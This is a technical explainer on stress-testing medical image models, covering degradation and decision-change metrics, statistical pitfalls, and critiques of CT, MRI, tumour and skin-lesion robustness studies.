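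D also does not measure how well the model performs on unaltered images. In the polyp study, the network with the smallest increase in boundary error still had larger boundary errors than a competitor, both on clean images and on average across the corrupted ones. The score on clean images should therefore be reported with D. For people choosing a model to use, Boone and colleagues also offer a weighted mean score that includes the clean images with a weight of 1. In the example, this mean is 0.85.

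Some papers divide the fall in score by the clean score and report a percentage, as the knee MRI study does for its measure of image quality. A fall of 0.08 is 9% of a clean score of 0.90 but 16% of a clean score of 0.50. Either the absolute or the percentage fall is usable, but readers need to know which one is reported.

D is negative if the model does better on the altered images. For measures where a higher value is worse, the subtraction is reversed. One such measure is the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance, roughly the largest gap between the predicted and reference outlines after ignoring the worst 5%. If the model marks nothing, there is no outline to measure from and the distance is infinite, so Boone and colleagues left such scans out of the average and reported how many there were. With this method, if a model marks nothing on six of ten noisy scans and has a distance of 2 mm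 on each of the other four, the mean is 2 mm, which looks excellent despite the six failures. The Dice score avoids this problem by counting each empty outline as 0.

### Counting changed decisions

For a yes-or-no classifier, the tester can also measure the decision change rate, which is the share of cases whose decision differs between the original image and an altered copy at the same operating threshold.

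Changes in opposite directions cancel out in accuracy but add up in this rate. If darkening the photographs turns 8 of 100 lesions from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same and the decision change rate is 16%. In general, for N cases,

change in accuracy = (wrong-to-right − right-to-wrong) / N

decision change rate = (wrong-to-right + right-to-wrong) / N

Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TIVS*, give both formulas and a real case from outside medicine. They asked a vision-language model 64 yes-or-no questions about pictures, before and after shuffling the image features inside it. Accuracy was 78.1% both times, but four answers changed, two from wrong to right and two from right to wrong.

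Predictions that change from right to wrong should be counted separately from those that change from wrong to right, and each count should be split into diseased and healthy cases. If darkening a set of skin photographs makes a model miss 8 melanomas it had detected and correctly classify 8 harmless moles it had misclassified, its accuracy stays the same even though it misses 8 more cancers.

With more than two possible answers, a change can also go from one wrong answer to another. The models that Khoramfar and colleagues tested had to distinguish two kinds of brain tumour in 90 patients, and could also answer "unsure". Reversing the order of the slices, which doesn't alter the medical content, changed the answer for between 5.6% and 48.9% of patients, depending on the model and the type of scan. Khoramfar and colleagues compare this with the 66.7% expected from a model that picks one of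 the three answers at random each time. Evenly split guesses on a yes-or-no task would give 50%, so a decision change rate of 40% on such a task would be close to the rate for guessing.

The rate depends on the patients as well as on the model, because decisions near the threshold change most easily. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a version of this for the raw scores, one per label, that classifiers convert into probabilities. The top label can change only if its lead in raw score on the original image is at most √2 times the size of the overall shift in those scores. Young and colleagues found a median change in melanoma probability of only 0.014 across three sets of photographs, yet in one set 16 of 101 lesions received a different decision under at least one alteration. A test set full of doubtful lesions will give a higher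 rate than a screening population, so the size of the changes in probability is worth reporting too.

A model's predictions can be wrong even if they rarely change when its inputs are altered. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reports that many wrong predictions were stable in models trained on a retinal imaging task.

Similar names can refer to different measurements. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) defines a "decision flip rate" as the share of pairs of refitted models that disagree about a patient, which measures the effect of retraining rather than of altering the image.

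### Changed under any transformation

The figure of 16 in 101 counts a lesion if any of several alterations changed its decision. Such a count grows with the number of alterations tried. If each transformation changes 3% of decisions, and does so independently of the others, the share of patients with at least one change after ten transformations is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 0.26

or about 26%. With thirty transformations it is 60%. The model is no worse in the second case. The tester has simply given it more chances to fail.

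The effects of different alterations are not independent, because patients near the threshold tend to be the ones whose results change each time. Young and colleagues found that the results for many lesions changed under several transformations. If each of ten alterations changed the results of 3% of patients, the combined figure would be 3% if they were always the same patients and 30% if no patient's result changed twice. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), which tests vision-language models on general images, reports a figure between these extremes. Adding text to the picture, the most disruptive alteration, changed the answer for about 23.9% of images, while 37.6% changed under at least one alteration.

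Two studies can therefore be compared on the combined figure only if they used the same alterations at the same strengths. The rate for each transformation doesn't have this weakness. A tester who also reports the combined figure should state how many alterations went into it.

### When AUROC stays the same and patients are missed

Shifting every prediction by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC stays the same. In the following invented example, darkening the photographs lowers every melanoma probability by 0.15. The operating threshold is 0.31.

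| | Four melanomas | Four harmless moles | AUROC | Melanomas found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80, 0.55, 0.42, 0.36 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.22, 0.18 | 0.875 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Darkened | 0.65, 0.40, 0.27, 0.21 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.875 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The melanoma has the higher probability in 14 of the 16 possible pairs of one melanoma and one mole, both before and after, so the AUROC stays at 14/16, or 0.875. But sensitivity falls from 100% to 50%, and three of the eight patients get a different decision.

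Lowering the threshold to 0.16 would restore all eight decisions if every photograph were equally dark, but a clinic is more likely to receive a mixture. A melanoma in a dark photograph would then score 0.21, below a harmless mole in a normal one at 0.25, and no threshold would classify both correctly. Calculating AUROC on the altered images alone does not reveal this problem, because no dark photograph is compared with a normal one.

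*Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* found the same pattern in real networks. In most of its tests on chest films and skin lesions, AUROC changed little, but the true and false positive rates changed even though the threshold stayed the same. A robustness test for any model with a fixed decision threshold should therefore report both rates as well as AUROC.

### Comparing each patient with the same patient

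A robustness test has a statistical advantage over most comparisons because every altered image can be compared with its own original. Some patients' scans are much harder to outline than others, and subtracting each patient's score on the altered image from their score on the original removes most of that variation.

Suppose 100 patients have Dice scores with a standard deviation of 0.10, and blurring lowers the score by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between patients. If the tester treats the clean and blurred scores as two unrelated groups, the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from −0.018 to 0.038, so there may be no effect. If the tester instead uses the difference between each patient's two scores, the interval runs from 0.006 to 0.014, so there is clearly a small effect.

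Testing a model on 20 altered copies of each of 100 patients' images gives 2,000 results, but not 2,000 independent cases. If the model fails on one copy of a difficult scan, it will probably fail on the others. If each patient has m copies, and the results for two copies of the same image have a correlation of ρ, the copies carry roughly as much information as N independent cases, where N is the total number of copies divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 copies per patient and a correlation of 0.8, N is 2,000 / 16.2, or about 123. A confidence interval that assumes 2,000 independent cases would be about four times too narrow.

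The usual remedy is to bootstrap by patient. The computer draws 100 patients at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats, and includes all the copies of each drawn patient's images. It then calculates the degradation score or decision change rate, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. If a patient has several lesions or scans, these must also stay together.

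Qiao and colleagues did the equivalent in a larger experiment, with 192 questions about 32 images. They averaged the results of three random shuffles for each question, then resampled the images 10,000 times, keeping each image's questions together. The mean change in accuracy was −0.17 percentage points, with an interval from −3.47 to 3.30. This small average change was still compatible with a loss of more than 3 points, and 4.69% of the individual answers had changed.

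### Variation between patients

The average drop in score may not match the drop for any individual patient. *Deep Learning Framework for Automated MRI Planimetry in Multiple Sclerosis* added noise to MRI scans and found that the network either outlined a scan well or failed completely, at a noise level that differed from scan to scan. A mean Dice score of 0.70 over 90 scans could mean that every scan scores 0.70, or that 70 scans score 0.90 and 20 score 0. Doctors would have a mediocre outline to correct for every scan in the first case, but in the second they would have a good outline for most scans and nothing usable for the rest.

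Boone and colleagues capture part of this with a second version of their formula, which replaces the fall in the mean with the rise in the standard deviation between patients. In the 90-scan example, the standard deviation is 0 if every scan scores 0.70, and about 0.37 if 20 of them fail. But it returns to 0 if the model fails on every patient, because the scores are then all 0. The measure is therefore informative only alongside the mean, and the number of complete failures is easier to understand than either.

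### Many comparisons

Ten transformations at five levels give 50 comparisons with the clean score. If none of the alterations had a real effect, two or three comparisons on average would still be significant at the 0.05 level by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, so each one needs a p-value below 0.001. Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms and never detects fewer real effects. Testing one degradation score per transformation reduces the comparisons from 50 to 10.

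Boone and colleagues compared two types of network with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether the large ones mostly favour the same network. This test suits Dice scores because their distribution is often skewed. Boone and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction across the severity levels. Qiao and colleagues made no correction and described their intervals as exploratory, which is acceptable if the purpose is to find weaknesses worth a second test.

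Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real failures harder to establish, which is a drawback in a safety test. Suppose that blurring changes the model's answer from right to wrong on 12 of 100 lesions and from wrong to right on 4, so accuracy falls by 8 percentage points. McNemar's exact test, which calculates how likely 16 changes are to split at least this unevenly by chance, gives a p-value of 0.077. That isn't significant even before correction, but it doesn't show that the model copes with blur. The confidence interval is more useful here because it shows how large a loss is still consistent with the data.

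If no decisions change among 100 patients, the true rate of change could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. With 30 patients, it could be almost 10%. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* used test sets of 30 scans each.

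## Testing segmentation models on CT and MRI

A hospital may have a test set of only thirty scans, because a specialist has to outline each organ or lesion by hand. The outlines also complicate the test, because the tester has to keep them aligned with the altered images.

### Keeping the reference outline aligned

The reference outline is a mask, an image the same size as the scan with 1 in every pixel inside the organ and 0 everywhere else. When an alteration moves the anatomy, the tester can either move the mask to match or move the predicted outline back and compare it with the original mask. In ROOD-MRI, Boone and colleagues moved the masks and then converted their values back to 0s and 1s. Moving the prediction back leaves the specialist's outline unchanged and lets the tester also compare the prediction with the one for the unaltered scan.

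Both methods slightly distort the edge of the outline. The tester can measure this distortion without running a model, by rotating the reference mask, rotating it back, and calculating its Dice score against the original. If the result is 0.97, even a perfect model would score only about 0.97. Small lesions lose the most, because a larger share of their pixels lie on the edge. Rotation can also push part of an organ out of the frame. If 5% of a liver is cut off and the model outlines the rest perfectly, the Dice score against the full mask is 2 × 95 / (100 + 95), or 0.974. The tester should therefore score only the region that both images show.

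Other alterations need different treatment:

| Alteration | What happens to the reference mask |
|---|---|
| Rotation, shift, flip, scaling, elastic deformation | It moves with the image |
| Noise, blur, contrast, brightness | It stays as it is |
| Lower resolution | It stays, or the tester reduces it too |
| Patient tilts between two slices | The tilted slices of the mask tilt too |
| Patient breathes during a slice | No single mask is exactly right |

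When a test lowers an image's resolution, whether to reduce the reference mask too is a matter of judgement. Suppose a lesion covers 2 by 2 pixels and the software merges every 4 by 4 block into one pixel. The lesion fills a quarter of its block, so rounding deletes it from the reduced mask, and missing it doesn't lower the model's score. If the tester keeps the original mask, missing the lesion lowers the score even though the image may no longer show it. Boone and colleagues reduced the masks, which is fair to the model. A hospital that wants to know what it would miss with a coarser scan should keep the original masks, or at least count the lesions that disappeared from the reduced ones.

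Breathing motion is harder to simulate because the organ moves while the scanner records a slice. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* left out this kind of motion, citing the lack of a matching mask as an obstacle. The omission matters because the paper cites a 2023 study in which radiologists found motion artefacts severe enough to affect the diagnosis in 30% of outpatient CT scans.

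Tests of models that outline the difference between two images also move one image relative to the other. *Image-Based Identification and Localisation of Changes in Intraoperative Brain Tumour Resection* (Jahouh, Jalba and Chamberland, 2025) describes a network that compares an MRI slice from before surgery with one taken during it and marks the tumour tissue that the surgeon has removed. The network's F1 score (equivalent to Dice for pixels) was 0.68 with shifts of up to 50 pixels, and 0.55 with added rotations of up to 30 degrees. The share of marked pixels that were correct fell from 0.66 to 0.45, while the share of removed tissue that the network found fell only from 0.80 to 0.75, so the rotations mostly caused false marks. The network was also trained on altered slices, so the drop does not measure robustness alone. The data came from only 65 patients, and Jahouh and colleagues warn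 that the network may have learned links between slices of the same patient.

### A CT scanner in software

The CT paper, by Jack Highton and colleagues, describes a test for a buyer who can't inspect a model's inner workings. The buyer needs only some local scans, outlines drawn on them by specialists, and the model's output. To try it out, Highton and colleagues trained several well-known networks on two public collections, one of livers and one of lung nodules, and kept 30 scans from each for testing.

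Earlier sections explained why noise drawn separately for each pixel does not look like CT noise. The simulator gets round this by taking the finished scan back to the stage at which a real scanner counts photons, adding the noise there, and rebuilding the image:

1. It converts each pixel from Hounsfield units to attenuation, the fraction of X-rays that a centimetre of tissue removes (strictly, the rate of exponential loss). The formula is μ = μ_water × (1 + HU/1000), and μ_water is 0.18 per cm. Air, at −1000 HU, gets 0, and liver at 60 HU gets about 0.19.

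2. It removes the scan's own noise with total variation denoising, which smooths small fluctuations but keeps sharp edges. Otherwise the new noise would come on top of the old.

3. It sends simulated X-rays through the slice from many angles and adds up the attenuation along each ray. The resulting table of sums is called a sinogram.

4. It adds Poisson noise for the limited number of photons and Gaussian noise for the electronics.

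5. It reconstructs the slice by filtered back projection, a standard method that sharpens the readings and spreads each one back along the path of its ray.

A ray through 30 cm of water has a total attenuation of 5.4, so a fraction e^(−5.4), or 0.45%, of its photons reach the detector. In one noisy lung scan, the best match came from a setting of 2.5 million photons per ray. About 11,300 of them would get through 30 cm of water, and the count would vary by about 0.9%. If the tester lowers the setting to 100,000, only about 450 get through and the count varies by 4.7%. Lowering this number is how the simulator imitates a lower radiation dose. (The printed formula adds the photon count directly to the sinogram, which can't be right as it stands, because the two are on different scales. Simulations of this kind normally convert the noisy count back with a logarithm, and presumably the code does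 too.)

The buyer often won't know the scanner's settings, so Highton and colleagues estimated them from the images. They divided the central slice into a 10 by 10 grid and measured the noise power spectrum in each square, which shows how much of the noise is fine grain and how much is coarse texture. Then they searched for the photon number, electronic noise and number of angles that best reproduced those spectra. Increasing the noise barely changed its texture, so the standard deviation in HU is enough to describe the severity. The match is less certain for patients whose bodies extend beyond the circular field of view, because the simulator treats everything outside the circle as air and so underestimates how many photons the body absorbs.

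To simulate metal implants, they inserted a steel rod into the spine at 20,000 HU, which makes it 21 times as attenuating as water. A rod 15 mm across stops about 99.7% of the photons in a ray through its centre. The detector readings for such rays contain almost no information about the tissue behind the rod, and the reconstruction spreads the errors across the slice as bright and dark streaks. Wider rods give worse streaks. A rod 5 mm across produced streaks like those in one of the real lung scans, but nothing in the lung collection resembled the effect of the widest rods.

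To simulate motion, they rotated every slice on one side of a chosen level, as if the patient had tilted once during the scan. This leaves a sudden break in the anatomy. In one series they increased the angle, and in another they kept it at 10 degrees and moved the break closer to the liver or nodule.

### When a larger fall is not a worse result

On the liver scans, the networks were a plain 3D U-Net, the same network with data augmentation in training, the same network with a narrow intensity window, and nnU-Net, a procedure that chooses the preprocessing, network and settings to suit the data. The paper reports clean Dice scores and degradation scores, the weighted average falls that the previous section defined. Because the fall is the clean score minus the score on altered scans, subtracting it from the clean score gives the weighted average Dice score on the altered scans themselves:

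| Liver network | Clean Dice | Noise degradation | Dice under noise | Metal degradation | Dice under metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D U-Net | 0.808 | 0.123 | 0.685 | 0.111 | 0.697 |
| 3D U-Net, augmented training | 0.862 | 0.128 | 0.734 | 0.106 | 0.756 |
| 3D U-Net, windowed | 0.908 | 0.217 | 0.691 | 0.155 | 0.753 |
| nnU-Net | 0.962 | 0.061 | 0.901 | 0.070 | 0.892 |

nnU-Net is best in every column. The comparison between the plain and windowed U-Nets is more interesting. Windowing cuts off all values outside −60 to 160 HU, the range of the liver and its surroundings, and this makes the liver easier to find on a good scan. It also makes noise larger relative to the range that remains. Highton and colleagues conclude that windowing greatly reduced robustness, and by their score it did, since the fall rose from 0.123 to 0.217. Yet under noise both networks end up at about 0.69. The windowed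 network simply had further to fall.

The paper also says that windowing worsens performance on noisy and streaked scans, but the weighted averages contradict this. The windowed network scores the same as the base 3D U-Net under noise and 0.056 higher under metal. It may still be worse at the strongest levels, where its score dropped faster, so a buyer who expects very noisy scans should check those levels separately. For anyone else, these figures are a reason to prefer the windowed network. However, it isn't clear how the two networks differed, because a list of training settings gives the base 3D U-Net a cut-off at −57 and 164 HU, which is almost the same window.

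Including nnU-Net's alterations in training raised the 3D U-Net's Dice score on liver scans by about 0.05, on clean and noisy scans alike. This is useful, but it did not clearly improve robustness, which the paper measures by how much the score degrades. The degradation from noise was 0.123 without the alterations and 0.128 with them, and the degradation from metal was 0.111 and 0.106. With 30 scans, and a standard deviation of about 0.09 in Dice score between scans, differences of 0.005 could easily be chance. The paper's conclusion attributes part of nnU-Net's advantage to the alterations, but these results don't support the claim in its text that they made the 3D U-Net more robust to noise.

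On the lung scans with metal artefacts, the network trained with augmentation drew worse outlines than the plain one, with a Dice score of 0.557 against 0.584. The artefacts lowered its score by less (0.143 against 0.167), but its score on clean scans was also lower (0.700 against 0.751).

The ranking can even depend on the measure. Highton and colleagues also turned the lung outlines into boxes to compare the networks with RetinaNet, which detects objects by drawing boxes around them. They scored the boxes by average precision, which combines the share of boxes that are right with the share of nodules found. Under noise, nnU-Net had the smallest fall in Dice, 0.031 against 0.050 for the plain U-Net, but the largest fall in average precision, 0.085 against 0.067. This is probably because large nodules dominate a Dice score calculated over all the nodule pixels in a scan, while each nodule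 counts equally as a box, so missing a few small ones lowers average precision more. Noise lowered RetinaNet's average precision by only 0.001, but metal lowered it by 0.228, nearly as much as it lowered the other networks' scores.

Noise also raised the scores for some patients' scans by hiding nodule-like features that the networks had wrongly marked on the clean scans. Across the whole set, missed nodules outweighed this gain.

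One mild noise level, 10 HU, carries 82% of the total weight in the noise scores for the lung scans. The paper lists six weights for seven noise levels, presumably because a final zero is missing. It gives no separate weights for the liver scans, so readers can't tell how much of the windowed network's 0.217 comes from noise that is common in hospital scans.

The paper declares that five of its six authors worked for or had founded Aival, a company that tests medical AI. They trained the networks themselves, using freely available kinds, so there was no product to favour. But Aival has an interest in showing that buyers need this sort of test, which is a reason to check the text against the numbers, and the paper prints these in enough detail to do so. It does not include a trial on a commercial product whose inner workings were hidden from the testers.

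### Artefacts that give away the answer

Motion appeared to have almost no effect on any of the liver networks, whose scores fell by 0.003 or less. But the break in the anatomy was always at or below the lowest slice of the liver. A tilt halfway up the liver would be a harder test, and these results don't show how the networks would perform on it.

The test had a worse problem on the lung scans, where it gave away part of the correct outline. The average score fell as the break approached a nodule from below, then rose again when the break reached the nodule's lower edge. There the break formed a sharp boundary exactly where the correct outline ended, so a network that followed the break drew a better outline. Scores also rose for some patients and fell for others, which increased the variation between patients while the average hardly changed.

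The steel rod test has a weaker version of the same fault. Highton and colleagues extended the rod 15 mm above and below the annotated region so that streaks would cover every relevant slice. The streaks are therefore centred on the nodules, a hint that a model would not have in practice. This placement also makes the test severe, because a real implant may miss the nodule altogether.

They recommend choosing the position and length of such artefacts at random. The tester should draw the positions without looking at the masks, use the same ones for every model, and repeat the test with several draws. The tester can then split the results by whether the artefact touched the lesion, which separates the damage the artefact does from the cue it gives.

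Promptable models outline whatever structure a user marks with a click or a box. In a test, software usually has to produce the prompt, most easily by drawing a box around the reference mask. This box still shows where the tumour is when noise has hidden it, so the model can score fairly well by filling in the box. A doctor looking at the noisy scan might have put the box elsewhere. A more realistic test would take prompts from people who have seen only the altered image, or at least move the boxes by random amounts.

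When testers alter an image spatially, they must also move the prompt. If they rotate a 40 × 20 pixel box by 15 degrees and then draw an upright box around it, the new box measures about 44 × 30 pixels and has 63% more area. The model then receives a less precise prompt as well as a rotated image. Drawing a new box around the rotated mask instead avoids most of this loss of precision.

### Brain MRI under eleven alterations

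The CT work builds on ROOD-MRI, in which Boone and colleagues tested networks on three tasks. The easiest was outlining the ventricles, the large fluid-filled spaces in the brain (132 test scans). Outlining the hippocampus, a small structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, was harder (52 scans). The hardest was outlining white matter hyperintensities, bright patches linked to ageing and damaged blood vessels, which vary in size, shape and location (159 scans).

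Boone and colleagues removed or corrected scans that already had artefacts, then applied eleven alterations at five levels. A standard U-Net whose training had included no alterations except flips, apart from the random choice of which part of the scan it saw, gave these degradation scores:

| Alteration | Hippocampus | Ventricles | Bright patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rician noise | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
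| Smoothing | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Ghosting (faint repeated copies of the head) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Contrast compression | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Rotation and shift | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Elastic deformation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Average of all eleven | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Noise was by far the most damaging alteration. When its standard deviation rose from 0.16 to 0.32 times that of the image, the mean Dice score at least halved on every task. In one patient with many bright patches, the network marked nothing on the slice shown at noise levels of 0.32 and above. Boone and colleagues write that a trained reader can still outline the patches at 0.80. If so, the network is failing to use information that is still in the image.

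Rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 40 mm did little harm to the network's performance. These are among the alterations developers most often use in training, so the network would have passed a test limited to common training alterations, and its main weakness would have gone undetected.

Contrast compression shows why testing on one task can't replace testing on another. It reduces the differences between bright tissues and increases those between dark ones. The patches are bright on the scans used to find them, so they become harder to distinguish from the surrounding tissue, while the ventricles are dark and stay easy to see.

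Most failures were missed tissue, but some alterations produced false outlines. After smoothing, the network mistook the skull for bright patches and the sinuses for ventricles. Ghosting sometimes placed a faint copy of the skull across the brain, where it looked like a patch. Boone and colleagues point out that such errors are harder to catch in use. An outline with half the tissue missing gives a suspiciously small volume, but false tissue can offset the loss and make the total look normal.

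They also changed one design choice at a time. Networks often process a scan in cubes, because a graphics card can't hold all of it during training. Mild simulated motion lowered one patient's ventricle score from 0.96 to 0.88 with 96 mm cubes, and from 0.93 to 0.46 with 32 mm cubes, though a person would hardly notice the difference between the scans with and without motion. Blur destroys fine detail, and a network given only a small cube has little other information to use.

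Replacing the first half of the U-Net with a transformer, which relates distant parts of its input to one another, also helped against noise, blur and low resolution. At the strongest smoothing, the U-Net's mean ventricle score was 0.04, while the transformer version stayed above 0.50 at every level. On clean scans, the two scored 0.96 and 0.97 on this task, so testing only on clean scans would have revealed almost none of this difference.

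Training on altered scans removed much of the weakness. When Boone and colleagues added noise to just 10% of the training images, the hippocampus network's degradation score for noise fell from 0.38 to 0.01. But each network withstood noise only up to about the strongest level in its training images, and its score dropped sharply beyond that. With all eleven alterations in training, the average degradation fell from 0.12 to 0.03 for the hippocampus and from 0.18 to 0.08 for the bright patches. Even then, ghosting lowered the score for the patches by 0.19. As with MedMNIST-C, the training and the test used the same kinds of alteration, so developers can expect at most these gains against unforeseen artefacts.

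### Heart and prostate scans

In *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations*, Vaish, Meister and colleagues (2025) looked for training methods that improve robustness without imitating any particular artefact. They tested nnU-Net on 50 heart scans and 19 prostate scans, using 14 alterations, most of them also used in ROOD-MRI, at five levels.

One of their methods, MixUp, blends two training scans and blends their masks in the same proportions. The other, Auxiliary Fourier Augmentation, adds a random wave pattern to the scan and leaves the mask alone. Both make images that no scanner would produce. Added to nnU-Net's usual training, they changed the Dice scores as follows:

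| Training | Heart, clean | Heart, altered | Prostate, clean | Prostate, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alterations | 0.891 | 0.755 | 0.789 | 0.705 |
| nnU-Net's usual alterations | 0.925 | 0.801 | 0.825 | 0.730 |
| Usual, plus both methods | 0.921 | 0.862 | 0.829 | 0.770 |

The drop in score on heart scans with artefacts shrank from 0.124 to 0.059, with almost no loss on clean scans. So even nnU-Net, the most robust of the liver networks, scores considerably lower under a wider range of artefacts, and part of that loss is avoidable. On real scans from other sources, the gains were smaller, with the heart score rising from 0.870 to 0.880 and the prostate score by about 0.03.

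The 14 alterations were only partly new to the networks, although Vaish and colleagues stress that none appeared in training. nnU-Net's usual training already includes rotation, scaling, Gaussian noise, blur, contrast changes and simulated low resolution, all of which have close counterparts in the test. The wave patterns also closely resemble spike noise, in which a burst of radio interference corrupts one point of the raw MRI data and covers the image in stripes. The improvement on spike noise therefore does not show how the networks handle unseen artefacts. The improvement on ghosting is better evidence, because neither the usual alterations nor the new ones closely imitate it.

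### A brain tumour test with uncertainty

A segmentation model that fails on a poor scan does less harm if it also reports high uncertainty. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, tested this for brain tumours using only synthetic scans. A simulator generated 60 heads, most with a tumour, in four kinds of MRI contrast. The researchers trained on 42 heads, tuned on 8 and tested on 400 slices from the other 10.

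They compared a U-Net with an Attention U-Net, which learns to suppress irrelevant parts of the image, under eight alterations at five levels. Training had included flips and rotations but no noise or contrast changes. On clean slices both networks scored about 0.99, far above what real tumours would allow, as they acknowledge. These are the scores for the whole tumour at level 3:

| Alteration at level 3 | U-Net | Attention U-Net |
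|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.323 | 0.486 |
| Contrast shift | 0.393 | 0.241 |
| Blocked-out patches | 0.898 | 0.900 |
| Low resolution | 0.953 | 0.955 |
| Motion blur | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Brightness shift | 0.983 | 0.987 |

Scores fell abruptly as noise increased. The Attention U-Net scored 0.989 and 0.986 at levels 1 and 2, then 0.486, 0.193 and 0.089 at levels 3 to 5. A tester who had stopped at level 2 would have called it robust. Because the scans are synthetic, the results don't show what level of noise would cause this drop on a real scanner, but the same abrupt drop appears in ROOD-MRI with real brain scans.

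They measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, running the network 30 times on the same image, with a random part of the network switched off each time, and averaging the results. Unlike test-time augmentation, this method doesn't alter the input. Uncertainty is high where the averaged probabilities are spread over several labels, and averaging it over the slice gives a single score.

The averaged outlines scored 0.911 under level 3 noise, compared with 0.486 for a single run, and Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal credit the averaging. But the first figure comes from 120 slices that all contain tumour, and the second from all 400, many of which contain none. On a slice without tumour, a common scoring method gives 1 for a blank output and 0 for even one false pixel. If they scored such slices this way, specks of false tumour on empty slices could explain most of the gap. About 47% of the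 slices in the collection contain tumour, so a method that scored 0.911 on those and 0 on the rest would average about 0.43. Running both methods on the same slices would show how much of the gap comes from averaging.

Calibration worsened under some alterations. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the network's confidence and how often it was right, was 0.003 on clean slices, 0.025 under noise, 0.101 under the contrast shift and 0.196 with patches blocked out. With patches blocked out, the network's confidence was therefore too high or too low by about 20 percentage points on average.

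They also tested whether the uncertainty score could identify failed slices, defined as those with a Dice score below 0.65. The AUROC was 0.843 under noise and 0.992 under the contrast shift, high enough that the score would be useful for flagging failures. But it was below 0.5 for blocked-out patches (0.293), motion blur (0.252), low resolution (0.160) and defocus (0.109). Under defocus, a failed slice had lower uncertainty than a successful one in about 89% of comparisons, so a doctor who checked the most uncertain slices first would tend to reach the failures last.

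Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal attribute the poor figures partly to the small number of failures under milder alterations. Another, simpler cause may be that they average the uncertainty over the whole slice. Most of the uncertainty lies along the tumour's edge, so a small tumour, which has a short edge, gets a low average. Yet blur is most likely to spoil the segmentation of small tumours. Averaging only over the predicted tumour and its border might fix this, though slices where the network marks no tumour would need a different rule.

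One proposal is to send the most uncertain quarter of slices to a specialist, which raised the Dice score of the rest from 0.990 to 0.994. That test used only clean slices, which needed almost no correction. With defocused images, the same rule would have left most of the failures unreviewed and sent good outlines to the specialist.

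## Testing skin lesion classifiers

A skin lesion classifier returns a probability, so the tester only needs to compare decisions and has no outlines to keep aligned. Dermatology also suits the test because a mole has no natural upright position and whoever photographs it chooses the angle, distance, lighting and focus, whereas hospital staff position patients for a chest film in much the same way each time. *Skin Cancer Classification With Deep Learning*, a 2022 review, notes that smartphone pictures vary greatly in zoom, perspective and lighting. The German study *Domänenübergreifende diagnostische Genauigkeit eines DL‐CNN* (2026) points out that such pictures matter because few family doctors, remote services or self-examination apps have access to a dermatoscope, the magnifier used for dermoscopy.

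A second photograph of a skin lesion takes only seconds and does the patient no harm, whereas a second CT scan exposes them to more radiation. Researchers can therefore compare how artificial alterations and real variation between photographs affect a classifier.

### Sixteen changed decisions in 101

Young and colleagues, whose network missed the melanoma when its image was rotated, trained networks to distinguish melanomas from nevi (moles). They used SE-ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer design, starting from weights already trained to recognise everyday objects. Each model was an ensemble of five networks trained on different portions of the data, and its output was the average of their probabilities. The team trained four ensembles on different mixes of images. The results below are for the ensemble trained on all the images, both dermoscopic pictures and ordinary close-ups. The other three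 behaved similarly.

The most realistic test set came from a veterans' hospital in San Francisco. It held 101 lesions from consecutive patients whose doctors had sent photographs to a dermatologist elsewhere. The team did not select cases for image quality, but when a lesion had several pictures, it chose the one or two that seemed most representative. Fourteen dermatologists used the same photographs to say which lesions they might biopsy. The team set the ensemble's operating threshold for this set at 20.9% to match the dermatologists' sensitivity.

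Each photograph was rotated, flipped horizontally and changed in brightness and contrast. For 16 of the 101 lesions (15.8%), at least one altered copy received a different decision from the original. Across all the test sets, this share ranged from 6.5% to 22%.

The paper's abstract describes these 16 changed decisions as false positive or false negative predictions. The model's error was sometimes on the altered copy and sometimes on the original photograph. The description is accurate either way, because a lesion can't be both a melanoma and a mole, so if two copies get different answers, one must be wrong. A clinic can therefore find some of a model's errors by counting changed decisions, without knowing any of the diagnoses.

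### How small changes cross a threshold

The median change in probability was only 0.014, which seems too small to change the decision for one lesion in six, but a quarter of the changes were at least two and a half times that size. This follows from the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which was 0.035. Since the 25th percentile must lie between zero and the median, the 75th must lie between 0.035 and 0.049.

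The larger changes probably affect the lesions nearest the threshold. The network converts its raw score into a probability along an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat close to 0 and 1 and steeper in between. If an alteration raises the raw score by 0.5, a probability of 0.02 becomes 0.03, but a probability of 0.20 becomes 0.29. The probabilities for obviously harmless moles therefore hardly change, and if there are many of these moles, they keep the median change low.

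In an invented example with a threshold of 0.209, altering the images changes the predicted probability by 0.01 for 80 of 100 lesions, all far from the threshold. The other 20 have probabilities between 0.15 and 0.27, which change by 0.07. The median change is 0.01, yet all 20 could cross the threshold. Each lesion also has many chances to cross because its image is altered many times.

A report that gives only the median change can make a model look much steadier than it is. The tester can also report how many lesions had an original probability close to the threshold, say within 0.05.

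### Repeat photographs from the same visit

Clinics often photograph a lesion several times at one visit, from different angles and distances. The San Francisco set had such repeat photographs for 79 lesions, and the ensemble gave inconsistent decisions for 24 of them (30%). The lesions had no time to change between photographs, so the inconsistency comes from the photography and the model.

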